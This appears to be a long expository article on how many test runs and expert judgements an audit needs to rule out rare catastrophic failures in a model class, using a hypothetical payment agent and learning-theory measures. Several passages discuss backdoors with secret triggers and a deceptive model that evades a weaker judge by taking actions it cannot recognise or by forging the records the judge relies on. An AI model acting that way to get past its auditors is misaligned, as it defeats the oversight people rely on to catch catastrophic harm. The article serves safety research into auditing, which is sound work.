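# The sample cost of auditing large model classes for rare, catastrophic failures

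## Rare failures, audits and the two costs of checking

A safety audit examines an AI system, usually before release, to establish whether it will do serious harm. Auditors mostly run the system on a set of inputs and look at what it does. This works well for finding common faults, but much less well for finding a fault that appears only under some rare condition, such as one particular phrase in a request, because the test set may not contain that condition. According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), evaluation sets for language models typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

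Checking more cases costs money in two ways. Running a model on an input takes computer time, which is usually cheap. Deciding whether the result was a disaster can take a specialist's time, which is usually expensive. An auditor who can afford a million runs may be unable to pay for a thousand decisions, so it matters which of the two an audit uses and how fast the number grows.

### What counts as a catastrophe

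In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a model of learning in which some events are too bad to allow even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 mph in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. An agent works through a series of episodes, and each episode produces a transcript of what the agent observed, what it did, and a reward between 0 and 1. Christiano measured a learning algorithm by the probability of a catastrophic transcript and by the total reward if no catastrophe occurs. A single catastrophic transcript in real operation counts as immediate failure, however much reward came before it.

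An oracle is a trusted judge that decides which transcripts are catastrophic. For a weak system, it could be a quality-assurance analyst who reads them. The oracle can judge invented transcripts as well as real ones, so judging can begin before the agent is deployed. Christiano used this to search for failures in advance and retrain the agent on them. After deployment, the agent can no longer consult the oracle, because nobody has time to review each action first.

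The oracle should mark a transcript as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible, meaning that people have a right to expect the agent to handle them. Both conditions protect an assumption the model needs, which is that some policy (a rule for choosing actions from observations) never produces a catastrophic transcript, whatever the environment does. An oracle that judged only outcomes would blame a self-driving car when a pedestrian falls onto it from a bridge. If the environment could produce such outcomes at will, no policy could be safe, and an audit would have no safe policy to find.

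Which failures count as catastrophic is partly a matter of convention. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* defines behaviour as catastrophic if it must never occur in the real world, and gives the destruction of all life on Earth as an example. It classes a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian as undesirable but not catastrophic. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) sets a much lower threshold and counts any irreparable harm, including serious medical errors and discriminatory sentencing. The arithmetic of auditing is the same under either definition, as long as the acceptable number of failures is zero.

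### The payment agent

A hypothetical software agent pays invoices. Every request carries a 20-bit reference number, so there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible numbers. The auditor knows that the agent is one of 1,048,577 models. One of them is safe and always pays the right party. Each of the others behaves exactly like the safe one except at a single reference number, where it sends the money to the wrong account. No two of them fail at the same number.

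The *model class* is the set of models that the audited model might be, given what the auditor knows. Real auditors can have such knowledge. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, consider a web platform that tells a regulator what type of model it uses, such as decision trees, but not which one. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, allow the class to be all the policies that a specified training pipeline produces. In *XAudit* (2022), the auditor also knows the class but can only query the hidden model, and the auditor's effort is measured in queries.

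A model's *failure condition*, or *trigger*, is the set of inputs on which it behaves catastrophically. This set has one element for a faulty payment agent and is empty for the safe agent. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) defines a trigger set similarly, as the inputs on which a hidden internal variable switches the model to different behaviour.

*Description length* is the number of bits needed to specify a model in some fixed language. All the faulty variants share one long description of how to pay invoices, and each needs 20 further bits to specify its own reference number. Making the reference numbers one bit longer doubles the number of variants. Large classes therefore arise easily, because a modest increase in what a model can express may double the number of ways it could go wrong.

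A *run* is one execution of the agent on one request. An *adjudication*, or judgement, is a trusted decision on whether the result was catastrophic. Suppose a run takes a tenth of a second and an investigator needs ten minutes to trace a payment to its rightful recipient. Running the agent on every reference number would then take about 29 hours, and adjudicating every result would take about 175,000 hours, or some 84 years of full-time work.

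The auditor could avoid most of that labour with a trusted copy of the safe model, since a computer could compare the two outputs for every number. The example therefore assumes that there is no such copy, and that a misdirected payment does not look odd by itself. It also assumes that the agent always does the same thing with the same reference number, which language models often do not. Jones and colleagues measured the probability that a sampled output for a given query shows a bad behaviour, and found many queries where that probability was small but above zero. A single clean run on such a query is therefore only weak evidence that the bad behaviour will not appear on a later run.

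A *flagged case* is one that a check cannot clear and passes on for adjudication. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) builds a theory of learning around this option. For each input, the learner must either give an accurate answer or reply "I don't know", in which case it observes the answer. A single inaccurate answer makes the whole run a failure, so the only quantity left to minimise is the number of "I don't know" replies.

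Judgements gradually shrink the class to the *surviving models*, those that agree with every judgement so far. Auditors already use this idea on real systems. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) describes a fairness audit of black-box language models in which the auditor tracks all the surrogate models that match the black box's scores, within a tolerance, on the examples queried so far. As queries accumulate, the range of fairness values among these surrogates narrows.

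All such reasoning assumes *realizability*, meaning that the true model belongs to the class. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), which studies a learner that copies a demonstrator, describes this as the imitator being able to "conceive of the demonstrator". In the payment example, it means that the agent has at most the one kind of fault the auditor has listed. An agent that misdirects payments on 29 February is outside the class, and an auditor could clear every reference number in March without learning anything about that fault.

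### Three questions that audits confuse

An auditor who declares the payment agent safe might mean that its failure rate is low, that none of the models it could still be would ever fail, or that it will handle the present request correctly. These are the rate question, the existence question and the input question. For the rate question, roughly 3,000 tests without a failure are enough to rule out a failure rate of one in a thousand. The existence question can take about a million judgements, and the input question takes one.

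The rate question is whether one fixed model's probability of failure on inputs from a stated distribution is below some threshold *p*. The Alignment Research Center writes this probability as P(C(M(x))), where x is a random input, M(x) is the model's action and C is a detector that fires on catastrophes. Srivastava calculates that random testing needs ln(1/η)/ε queries to hit a trigger of probability ε with confidence 1 − η. This number does not depend on the size of the model class. For a trigger probability of one in a thousand and 95% confidence, it is about 3,000.

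A model with a low failure rate can still cause regular failures in use. If all reference numbers are equally likely, each faulty variant fails on one request in 1,048,576, or just under one in a million. Every model in the class would therefore pass a threshold of one in a million without any testing. Yet at a firm that handles ten million requests a day, a faulty agent would misdirect nine or ten payments daily. The failure rate also depends on the distribution of inputs. Srivastava gives the example of an autonomous car whose test data contain hardly any snow and whose owner drives only in a snowy region. Similarly, the payment agent would fail much more often if a large customer printed the same reference number on all its invoices and that number happened to be the trigger.

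The existence question is whether any surviving model could ever fail, regardless of the distribution. Godinot and colleagues observe that in ordinary detection audits, where an auditor must witness misconduct to prove it, proving its absence would require probing the entire input space. In the payment class, for example, a judgement that the agent correctly paid reference number 7 eliminates only the variant that fails at 7 and leaves the other 1,048,575 as plausible as before. Shihab and colleagues proved a closely matching result for an environment with M branches, in which each of M policies takes an unusual action on its own branch and all earn the same reward. An auditor needs about (1 − δ)M queries to identify the policy with probability 1 − δ. Each query reveals what the policy does in one state, so it is closer to a run than to a judgement, but the same counting argument applies.

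Audits of averages need far fewer samples. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) proves that an auditor can handle any finite class with a sample that grows only with the logarithm of the number of models. Going from 20-bit to 21-bit reference numbers raises that logarithm by about 5%, but it doubles the number of variants that an auditor has to rule out if no failure may be missed.

Auditing a large class does not always take many queries, even for the existence question. Shihab and colleagues stress that, in their result, the number of queries becomes very large only when each query can expose few of the candidates, as happens when faults are numerous and each affects few inputs. Suppose instead that every faulty payment agent misdirected payments for half of all reference numbers, each in its own pattern. Checking 20 reference numbers at random would miss a given variant with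 a probability of about one in a million.

The existence question also covers the danger that a platform switches models after the audit, which the rate question leaves out. In the setting of Godinot and colleagues, a platform may show the auditor one model and later replace it with another that gives the same answers on every audited input. An estimate of the first model's failure rate is little evidence about the replacement's. But both are surviving models, so an auditor who has ruled out failure in all the survivors has ruled it out in the replacement too.

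The input question is whether the current request is a trigger. One adjudication answers it for that request only. An operator could adjudicate every request, but then the agent would save little work. The Alignment Research Center assumes for its own example that filtering every output is prohibitively expensive, and adds that withholding an output might itself be catastrophic in a high-stakes situation with no safe fallback.

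Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, explain why this question differs from judging a model as a whole. They study backdoors, which are modifications that make a model misbehave on a secret trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues had earlier shown that some backdoors are undetectable when the defender must judge a model without a particular input to examine. A defender who has an input can predict what the unmodified model would have answered and compare the two answers. In the game that Christiano and colleagues define, the attacker fixes the original function, the trigger is drawn at random, and the attacker then chooses the altered function. For a defender with unlimited computing power, success depends on how rarely the two functions differ and on the VC dimension of the class, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the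 class can label in every possible way. The class of functions that are exceptional on exactly one input, like the faulty payment agents, has a VC dimension of 1, however many functions it contains.

However, if the attacker could choose both functions after seeing the trigger, the defender facing this same class could do no better than guess at random.

### Uncertainty about the model and uncertainty about the rule

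So far, the class has contained candidates for the audited model, but a second body of work uses the word for a set of candidates for the rule that determines which action is safe. Plaut and colleagues describe an agent that can ask a mentor for help but tries to ask as few questions as possible. The mentor follows a fixed policy, and the agent knows a class that contains it. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) has a similar setup, in which an adversary picks the mentor's policy from the class at the start. In this literature, the agent's own behaviour is known, but the agent doesn't know where that behaviour would be disastrous.

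The payment example also works when the agent's behaviour is known and the safety rule is unknown. Suppose the agent always pays the account printed on the invoice, and everyone knows this. Under one candidate rule, this is always safe. Under each of the other 1,048,576 candidates, it is safe except at one reference number, where the printed account belongs to a fraudster. A table with a row for each candidate and a column for each reference number, with the catastrophic payments marked, is the same as the table for the faulty models. In both cases, a judgement reveals the true entry in one column, and an answer of "fine" eliminates exactly one row, so the same count applies. However, realizability now requires the true rule to be in the class, and running the agent provides no information because everyone already knows what it will do.

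A comment under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a 2021 forum post about learning from a human demonstrator, reaches the same count by considering a learner's hypotheses. The learner has N hypotheses about the human, one of which is correct, and faces N risky decisions. Each time, N − 1 hypotheses favour one action and a single hypothesis objects. The majority is right on all but one decision, where the lone objector is the correct hypothesis and following the majority would be catastrophic. The learner cannot tell which decision that is, so it has to ask the human about all N. One of the underlying paper's authors replied that the decisions are not perfectly alike, since earlier answers rule out some hypotheses, but accepted the conclusion.

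### What the judge must be able to do

Every count of judgements assumes an adjudicator who is slow and expensive but correct. This assumption is reasonable for invoices, because an investigator with bank records and contracts can establish who should have been paid. It becomes less reasonable as the audited system grows more capable. In his 2016 proposal, Christiano acknowledged that a powerful system might take catastrophic actions that look harmless to a human, and called instead for a team of humans and AI more competent than the system being trained.

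The Alignment Research Center's default plan is to have a weaker but trusted AI model check the stronger one, with compensating advantages such as more time to think, the chance to question the stronger model, and separate experiments to test its claims. The organisation says it does not currently know how to build a detector with the properties it needs. A judge that catches catastrophic actions only occasionally would still help, because a deceptive model would trigger it more often than a benign one. But if the judge has no chance of recognising some catastrophic actions, and a deceptive model knows which ones, that model can take them and appear benign. A payment agent that could forge the bank records the investigator relies on would pass all 1,048,576 judgements, and adding more judgements would not help.

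## How many failure conditions a model class can express

The payment example assumed one faulty variant for every reference number. Auditors of real systems rarely get a list of possible faulty variants, but they may know something about the model's size, such as its program length or number of parameters. A limit on size is enough to work out how quickly the number of possible failure conditions grows.

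### Counting descriptions

Suppose a fixed language describes each model in a class by a string of at most L bits. There are 2^k strings of k bits, so there are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^L = 2^(L+1) − 1 strings of at most L bits. Each string describes at most one model, and each model has one failure condition, so the class contains fewer than 2^(L+1) failure conditions.

The number of failure conditions can grow this fast. Suppose a safe model has a description of c bits, and we append the clause "but if the input matches the pattern p, do the catastrophic thing". If p has k bits, there are 2^k possible patterns, and each produces a different failure condition. The new description is c + k bits long, plus a small overhead.

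Part of the overhead is the wording of the clause, which is the same for every pattern. The rest lets the interpreter find the end of the pattern. *A New Approach to Formal Language Theory by Kolmogorov Complexity* gives a code that does this with about 2 log k + 1 extra bits for a k-bit pattern (logs are base 2). The code starts with a row of 1s closed by a 0, which gives the number of bits in the length, followed by the length and then the pattern. A 20-bit reference number takes 29 bits in this code. If all the patterns have the same length, the clause can state that length once, and the extra bits become a fixed overhead.

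A model class with k bits to spare, beyond those needed for the safe model and the overhead, can express 2^k distinct failure conditions. Researchers dispute how many extra bits a deliberately treacherous model would need, but adding a simple exception to the safe model takes only the overhead and the k bits.

The upper and lower bounds are far apart. If the safe model takes a million bits, the upper bound exceeds 2^1,000,000, while 20 spare bits guarantee only 2^20 conditions. But the million bits stay fixed as the class grows, and each further spare bit doubles both bounds. The count also depends on the description language. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (Gács, 2021) proves that a universal language needs at most a constant number of extra bits compared with any other language, whatever the object described. A constant of 100 bits could still change the count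 by a factor of 2^100. An absolute count therefore means little unless the language is specified, but the rate of doubling is the same in every language.

### Descriptions, models and conditions

Counting descriptions can overstate the number of possible failures, because many descriptions can specify the same model. Adding ten bits that a program never reads, for example, gives 1,024 descriptions of a single model. Gács shows that the number of n-bit descriptions of an object is roughly 2^(n − K), where K is the length of its shortest description. A simple model therefore has a very large number of long descriptions, but only a bounded number of shortest ones.

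These duplicates don't add to an auditor's work, because two programs that always behave alike get the same result on every judgement. Models can also differ in harmless ways, such as how they word a receipt, and still fail on the same inputs. There are therefore at least as many descriptions as models, and at least as many models as failure conditions. Only the number of failure conditions matters to an auditor who wants to rule out failure.

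Gács shows that, for a universal language, the number of different objects whose shortest description has about n bits is within a constant factor of the number of valid n-bit descriptions. Duplicates therefore reduce the count by at most a constant factor, whereas in a badly designed language a class with 2^L descriptions could hold only a handful of conditions. Each of the exception clause's 2^k patterns describes a different trigger, so the clause alone gives at least 2^k different failure conditions.

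### Rare triggers are numerous

The exception clause also links the number of triggers to their rarity. If all inputs are equally likely, a random input matches a given k-bit pattern with probability 2^−k, and there are 2^k such patterns. Adding a bit to the pattern halves the failure rate of each faulty model and doubles the number of faulty models. An auditor looking for a failure with a probability of one in a million therefore has about a million possible triggers to consider.

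This changes little if some reference numbers are more common than others. The probabilities of all the exact matches add up to 1 under any input distribution, so at most a thousand reference numbers can each have a probability of one in a thousand or more. The other million or so must be rarer.

Exact matches are the simplest conditions, but a trigger might also test only k of the n input bits, as when an agent fails on every invoice whose reference number has certain digits in certain places. There are C(n, k) ("n choose k") ways to choose the positions and 2^k ways to set their bits, so there are C(n, k) · 2^k such conditions. A uniformly random input meets any given one with probability 2^−k.

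For the 20-bit reference numbers and k = 10, this gives 184,756 × 1,024, or about 189 million conditions, each of which an agent would meet about once in a thousand requests. Across all values of k, there are 3^20, or roughly 3.5 billion, because a condition can require each bit to be 0, require it to be 1, or ignore it. The number of conditions grows rapidly with input length. A trigger that tests 20 bits of a 1,000-bit input still has a probability of about one in a million, but there are about 3.6 × 10^47 such triggers, and specifying one takes about 158 bits.

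The auditor's work does not grow in proportion to these numbers, because the conditions overlap. Any reference number satisfies one condition for each choice of ten positions, so judging that the agent handled it correctly eliminates 184,756 conditions, or one in 1,024 of the total. In an exact-match class, the same judgement eliminates only one of 1,048,576 conditions, so that class is harder to clear even though it has fewer conditions.

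A rare trigger can have a short description. If the trigger is the first 1,000 binary digits of π, a random 1,000-bit input matches it with probability 2^−1,000, yet a short program can generate the digits, so the exception clause needs far fewer than 1,000 bits. A pattern may also be only partly regular. Gács recounts an example from the computer scientist Leonid Levin in which every second digit in a series of election results comes from π, so a description has to list only the other digits.

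Most long patterns cannot be shortened this way. *New Applications of the Incompressibility Method* proves this by counting descriptions. There are fewer than 2^(n−c) descriptions shorter than n − c bits, so less than a fraction 2^−c of all n-bit strings can be shortened by more than c bits. With c = 20, that is fewer than one string in a million. A class with 40 spare bits therefore omits nearly all 1,000-bit triggers, but it may contain a great many that are equally rare, so a low failure rate does not show how many bits were needed to write the failure into the model.

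### Three measures of a class

The number of failure conditions does not determine how many samples an audit needs to clear them. Learning theory has several better measures, which we can apply by treating each model as a function that gives 1 on the inputs where the model fails catastrophically and 0 everywhere else.

A class *shatters* a set of inputs if its members produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s on that set. The *VC dimension* of a class is the size of the largest set it shatters.

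The *Littlestone dimension* uses a tree instead of a set. *Littlestone Dimension and Its Dual* (Hatami and Lalov, 2026) describes a complete binary tree with an input at each branching point and the two branches below it labelled 0 and 1. The class shatters the tree if, for every path from the root to a leaf, some member's answers to the inputs on that path match the branch labels. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest tree the class shatters.

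Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, explain the tree as an adversary's plan. The adversary shows the learner the input at the root, waits for a prediction, declares it wrong and moves down the branch for the opposite label. A tree of depth d therefore forces d mistakes. Littlestone, who introduced the dimension in the 1980s, proved that the best deterministic learner makes no more mistakes than the depth of the deepest such tree.

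For a finite class, the dimension also follows from a recursion. A class with one member has dimension 0. For a larger class H, let H[x, y] be the members that give the answer y on input x. Then

Ldim(H) = 1 + max over x of min over y of Ldim(H[x, y]),

where x ranges over the inputs on which the members disagree. The adversary picks the input, and the smaller of the two remaining dimensions counts because the learner can predict the answer that would leave the larger one.

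Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, introduced the *star number* while studying how many labels a learner needs if it can choose its examples. It is the largest number s for which there are inputs x₁, …, x_s and members h₀, h₁, …, h_s of the class such that, among those inputs, each hᵢ with i ≥ 1 disagrees with h₀ only at xᵢ. The inputs form a *star set* and h₀ is its centre. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the star number as roughly the number of "singletons" one can embed in the class. In a safety audit, the natural centre is the safe model. For each input in a star set around it, the class contains a model that fails on that input and passes on all the others in the set.

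### Four classes compared

Suppose there are N possible inputs in numerical order, such as the payment agent's reference numbers, and each model class includes a model that never fails.

In the class of *thresholds*, a faulty agent misdirects every payment from some reference number t upwards. The VC dimension is 1, because the agent cannot fail at a lower number and pass at a higher one. The Littlestone dimension is larger, because an adversary can keep asking about the middle of the remaining range and leave half the candidates each time. *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (Daga and Ramu, 2026) gives its exact value for c thresholds as log c, rounded down, which is 20 for the payment agent's reference numbers. The star number is 2, because moving t by one step changes the answer either at t or just below it, while changing the answer at any more distant input also changes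 the answers at the inputs in between.

In the class of *intervals*, the agent fails on one unbroken block of reference numbers. The VC dimension is 2, because no interval produces fail, pass, fail on three inputs in order. Daga and Ramu found the exact formula for the number of mistakes needed to learn an interval and checked it in the proof language Lean. For N = 1,048,576 it gives 38, close to the 2 log N suggested by two binary searches, one for each end. They also showed that the obvious learner, which waits for a first failure and then searches for both ends, sometimes makes one more mistake than necessary. The star number is N, because a block may consist of a single reference number.

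*Single-exception* models are the payment agents of the original example. Their VC dimension is 1, since no member fails at two inputs. Their Littlestone dimension is also 1, by one step of the recursion, because whichever input the adversary picks, the answer "fails" leaves a single member, which has dimension 0. *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* (Hanneke and Xu, 2024) gives the same two values for single exceptions on an infinite domain. The star number with N inputs is N, with the safe model at the centre and one faulty variant for each input.

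The class of *all subsets* contains a model for every possible set of failures. It shatters the whole input space, so its VC dimension is N, the number of inputs. Hatami and Lalov use it as an example of a class whose Littlestone dimension is also N. Its star number is N too, the largest possible value, since a star set cannot have more elements than there are inputs.

The figures in brackets are for N = 1,048,576.

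| Class | Number of failure conditions | VC dimension | Littlestone dimension | Star number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | N + 1 (1,048,577) | 1 | log(N + 1), rounded down (20) | 2 |
| Intervals | N(N + 1)/2 + 1 (about 550 billion) | 2 | about 2 log N (38) | N (1,048,576) |
| Single exceptions | N + 1 (1,048,577) | 1 | 1 | N (1,048,576) |
| All subsets | 2^N | N | N | N (1,048,576) |

### Why dimension 1 is no comfort

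Thresholds and single exceptions have the same number of members and the same VC dimension. An auditor needs only one judgement to find out whether a threshold agent ever fails, because a faulty one always fails at the highest reference number. With single exceptions, each clean judgement rules out only one variant in a million. Of the three measures, only the star number is larger for single exceptions, the class that is harder to clear. The Littlestone dimension is larger for thresholds.

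The low values for single exceptions correctly measure how hard the class is to learn, but they don't measure how hard it is to audit. A learner that predicts "safe" until it sees a failure makes at most one mistake on this class, because the first failure reveals the trigger. One mistake in a million predictions is an excellent record in ordinary learning, but in a safety audit that mistake is the catastrophic failure the audit is meant to find.

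The general reason for the difference is that a class needs at least 2^d members to shatter d inputs or a tree of depth d, but only s + 1 members to have a star set of size s. Both dimensions are therefore at most the logarithm of the size of the class, and so at most L for models with descriptions of up to L bits. The star number can be nearly as large as the class itself, so it can double with each extra bit while both dimensions stay at 1.

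Hanneke and Yang show that the VC dimension never exceeds the star number, but the star number can be arbitrarily larger. For any VC dimension d and any larger star number s, they construct a class with one model for each subset of inputs 1 to d, which fails on exactly that subset, and one model for each input from d + 1 to s, which fails only on that input. The class shatters the first d inputs but no larger set, because a model that fails on an input beyond d fails nowhere else. All s inputs form a star set around the model that never fails. With d = 10 and s = 1,048,576, the class has 1,049,590 models, and only 1,024 of them account for its VC dimension.

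Another construction contains all the models with at most d exceptions among s inputs, and it also has VC dimension d and star number s. For d = 2 and s = 1,048,576, this class has the same number of members, VC dimension and star number as the class of intervals, but its Littlestone dimension is 2, compared with 38 for intervals. A learner that always predicts "safe" makes at most two mistakes on this class, whereas a learner that has to locate both ends of an interval may make many.

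Requiring each fault to have a minimum size lowers the star number. For intervals on the line from 0 to 1, the star number is infinite if there is no minimum width. Hanneke and Yang find that if every interval has width at least w, the star number is between 2/w and 2/w + 2, with 2/w rounded down. If every fault had to cover at least 1% of the line, the star number would be between 200 and 202, however finely one divided the line into inputs.

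The VC dimension is still the right measure for some safety problems, such as the backdoor game of Christiano and colleagues. In that game, the best defender's probability of error grows in proportion to the VC dimension times the largest share of inputs on which the attacker may alter the function, until the defender does no better than guessing. A low VC dimension helps because the defender can then predict the function's value on the suspect input from random samples of its values. The problem is different for an auditor who must clear every input before deployment, because that auditor isn't given a suspect input.

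### Applying the counts to neural networks

A neural network's architecture and parameters describe it completely, so the parameter count limits its description length. A billion 16-bit parameters take 16 billion bits, so an architecture of that size can compute at most 2^16,000,000,000 different functions. The true number is smaller because many parameter settings compute the same function. For example, reordering ten neurons within a layer, along with their connections, gives up to 3,628,800 equivalent settings.

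*The capacity of feedforward neural networks* (2019) avoids the duplicates by counting functions directly. It defines an architecture's capacity as the base-2 logarithm of the number of different functions the architecture can compute as its weights vary. This is the number of bits needed to specify one of those functions and an upper limit on the information the network can store during learning.

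Networks can express rare triggers. A threshold neuron outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs reaches some threshold. It detects a bit pattern if its weights are +1 for each bit that must be 1, −1 for each bit that must be 0, and 0 for each bit that can be either, and its threshold is the number of +1 weights. The sum then reaches the threshold only if every specified bit matches. One neuron can therefore detect any of the 3.5 billion conditions on a 20-bit reference number.

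Continuous inputs lead to the same result. A threshold neuron with two real-valued inputs divides the plane along a straight line, and such half-planes have a VC dimension of 3. But Hanneke and Xu note that the points of a circle form an infinite star set for half-planes, because a line can separate any one point from the others, however many are chosen. As the points get closer together, the weights need more digits, so the description length again limits how many triggers the neuron can distinguish.

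These results show what some setting of the weights can compute, but not which settings training reaches. Training starts from particular initial weights and adjusts them to fit data, so it may hardly ever produce an isolated exception that does not help fit the data. If so, the class an auditor faces would be much smaller than the architecture allows. Capacity cannot settle this, because it counts a function the same whether training finds it almost never or every time.

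The shortest description of the trained network would be a better guide than its parameter count, but an auditor has no general way to find it. Gács explains that a program can keep lowering an upper limit on its length, but nobody can tell in general when the limit has reached the true length.

Experiments offer some evidence that training can produce very irregular functions. Godinot and colleagues tested linear models, perceptrons (simple neural networks), decision trees and gradient-boosted trees on three tables of data, the largest with 22,268 rows. They measured how well each type could fit random labels, on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit. Tree-based models scored 1 on two of the tables, but no model scored above 0.2 on the third, which contains records of criminal defendants. The better a model could fit random labels, the more a platform could change the audited fairness measure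 after the audit without changing any answer the auditor had seen.

They also proved that if a class contains every possible labelling, no audit strategy protects against such changes better than random sampling, because an answer on one input gives no information about the others. From this and a related result, they conclude that auditors cannot check today's large production models more efficiently than by random sampling. This conclusion assumes that such models can fit any labels on the audited cases and remain accurate elsewhere, which the experiments did not test on large networks. Fitting random labels also shows only that training can produce exceptions present in the training data, and is weaker evidence about exceptions absent from that data.

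The limits of training are much less reassuring if someone plants the fault deliberately. Christiano and colleagues cite research in which attackers insert a backdoor into an already trained network, sometimes by more manual methods. An auditor who suspects this has to consider every function the architecture can compute.

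## The number of judgements needed to miss nothing

An auditor who has to consider every model in a class may not have to judge every input. If every model that might still be the agent would handle a request safely, the agent will too, so the auditor doesn't need to judge that request. The number of judgements then depends on how often the remaining models disagree and how many of them each judgement rules out.

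### The consensus rule

Under the *consensus rule*, the system decides a case without a judge only when all surviving models agree. For each new case, the system computes whether each surviving model would fail on it. It allows the case if none would and blocks it if all would. If only some would, it flags the case for a judge and then deletes every model that the judge's answer contradicts.

Li and colleagues call this the enumeration algorithm. It is one of the basic methods of "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning, their framework in which a learner may say "I don't know" but must never be wrong. The rule is safe because the true model is in the class at the start (realizability) and agrees with every correct judgement, so it is always among the survivors. When the survivors all make the same prediction, that prediction therefore matches what the agent will do.

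The surviving models disagree on every flagged case, so either answer eliminates at least one of them. No answer eliminates the true model. In a finite class H with |H| models, at most |H| − 1 can be eliminated, so the rule needs at most |H| − 1 judgements.

This limit holds for any sequence of cases, because an adversary in the KWIK framework chooses both the true model and every input. Li and colleagues wanted that generality for learners whose actions affect which inputs they meet next. Bayesian versions weight the models by probability, and Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2018) proved KWIK limits for one of them in *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors*.

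The consensus rule can greatly reduce the number of observations needed. In an example from Li and colleagues, a bar has n regulars. One of them, the instigator, starts a fight whenever present, unless another, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner wants to predict which groups will fight. With 20 regulars there are 1,048,576 possible groups, and an owner who only memorized each group's outcome might have to observe them all. But there are only 20 × 19 = 380 ways to choose an instigator and a peacemaker, so the rule needs at most 379 observations.

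Even an infinite class can require few judgements. If the answer to each input is a weighted sum of d known quantities with unknown weights, d well-chosen observations determine the weights, and the learner can calculate the answer to any input that is a weighted sum of earlier ones. Li and colleagues show that such a learner never has to output "I don't know" more than d times. However, each observation here is an exact number, which carries much more information than a judge's verdict of "safe" or "catastrophic".

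The limit counts judgements and ignores computing time. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015) points out that storing every surviving model can take an exponential amount of memory, although in some classes a program can check whether the models agree without listing them all. For the payment agent, the program needs only a list of the reference numbers already judged.

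The rule also gives little warning if the true model is outside the class. Li and colleagues note that if no model survives, the class must have been wrong. But only a judgement can delete a model, and the rule requires none where the surviving models agree. An agent that misdirects payments on 29 February could misdirect one with a reference number that an investigator cleared in March, and the rule would let the payment through.

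*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) applies a related idea to a handful of generative models instead of a whole class. Its algorithm either produces an output or abstains, and its risk is competitive with that of the safest models in the group, even though nobody knows which those are. The algorithm works only if the safe models' output distributions overlap.

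### Majority voting needs fewer corrections

The *halving algorithm* predicts whatever most of the remaining models predict, then deletes those that were wrong. Each mistake deletes at least half of the remaining models, so the algorithm makes at most log |H| mistakes. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) describes this strategy and traces it to work by Barzdin and Freivald in 1972. For the payment agent's 1,048,577 models, the limit is 20 mistakes, compared with 1,048,576 judgements under the consensus rule.

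The difference arises because the consensus rule flags a case even if only one model dissents, and the judgement may delete only that model. When a majority is wrong, the judgement deletes at least half of the class.

Any KWIK method can be converted into one that guesses whenever the original would output "I don't know". The new method makes at most as many mistakes as the original would have given "I don't know" outputs. Converting in the other direction can require exponentially more judgements. Li and colleagues give the example of a condition that holds only when certain bits of an n-bit input all have the required values. A learner that guesses "no" when uncertain makes at most n + 1 mistakes, but a learner that may not guess can need on the order of 2^(n/2) judgements. For n = 40, these figures are 41 mistakes and about a million judgements.

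In Angluin's version of majority voting, the learner proposes a complete description of the unknown set, and an oracle either confirms it or returns a counterexample. An auditor with such an oracle could check the payment agent with one question, because the oracle would either confirm that the agent always pays the right party or return the trigger that makes it fail. Angluin doubts that a human expert could answer such questions reliably and suggests random tests as a practical substitute, but these tests can establish only that the failure rate is low. Without an oracle, the halving algorithm's counterexamples come from real failures.

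### Why the large number is unavoidable

For a class of single exceptions, no rule needs fewer judgements in the worst case than the consensus rule. Angluin proves this with an adversary argument. Suppose a learner has to identify one secret string among the 2^n strings of n bits, and can ask whether any given string is the secret. The adversary answers "no" to every question and crosses that string off a list of all the strings, without choosing the secret in advance. While at least two strings remain on the list, any of them could be the secret, so a learner that stops and names one may be wrong. Each question removes at most one string, so the learner needs 2^n − 1 questions.

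The payment class also contains the safe model, which adds one more judgement. After 1,048,575 clean results, the agent could be safe or fail at the remaining number. The auditor must therefore judge all 1,048,576 numbers, which is |H| − 1.

This worst case occurs even without an adversary whenever the agent is safe, because every judgement comes back clean and the auditor has to continue to the end. If the agent is faulty, an auditor who judges the numbers in random order finds the trigger after about 524,000 judgements on average. Stopping early saves few judgements, because an auditor who wants at most a 1% chance of missing a given variant still has to judge 99% of the numbers.

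The argument also covers faults that affect more than one input. Angluin's general lemma requires only that every pair of candidate sets has the same intersection. Suppose each of 1,024 faulty variants fails on its own block of 1,024 reference numbers. One clean judgement inside a block rules out that block's variant, so the auditor needs 1,024 judgements instead of a million. The number of judgements needed depends on how many separate variants there are, even if their blocks together cover every reference number.

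All of this assumes that each judgement covers only one case. Angluin's lower bounds depend strongly on allowing questions only about sets that are themselves candidates, which here means single reference numbers. An investigator who could certify half of all the numbers in one step would finish very quickly, but by tracing a payment to its recipient, they learn nothing about other payments.

### N hypotheses and N decisions

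Paul Christiano applied the same reasoning to imitation learning in the comment under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. In his example, a learner has N hypotheses about a human and faces N risky decisions. Each hypothesis disagrees with the majority's choice on exactly one decision, with a different decision for each hypothesis. Christiano argued that because the hypotheses and the decisions are symmetrical, the learner has to ask the human about all N decisions.

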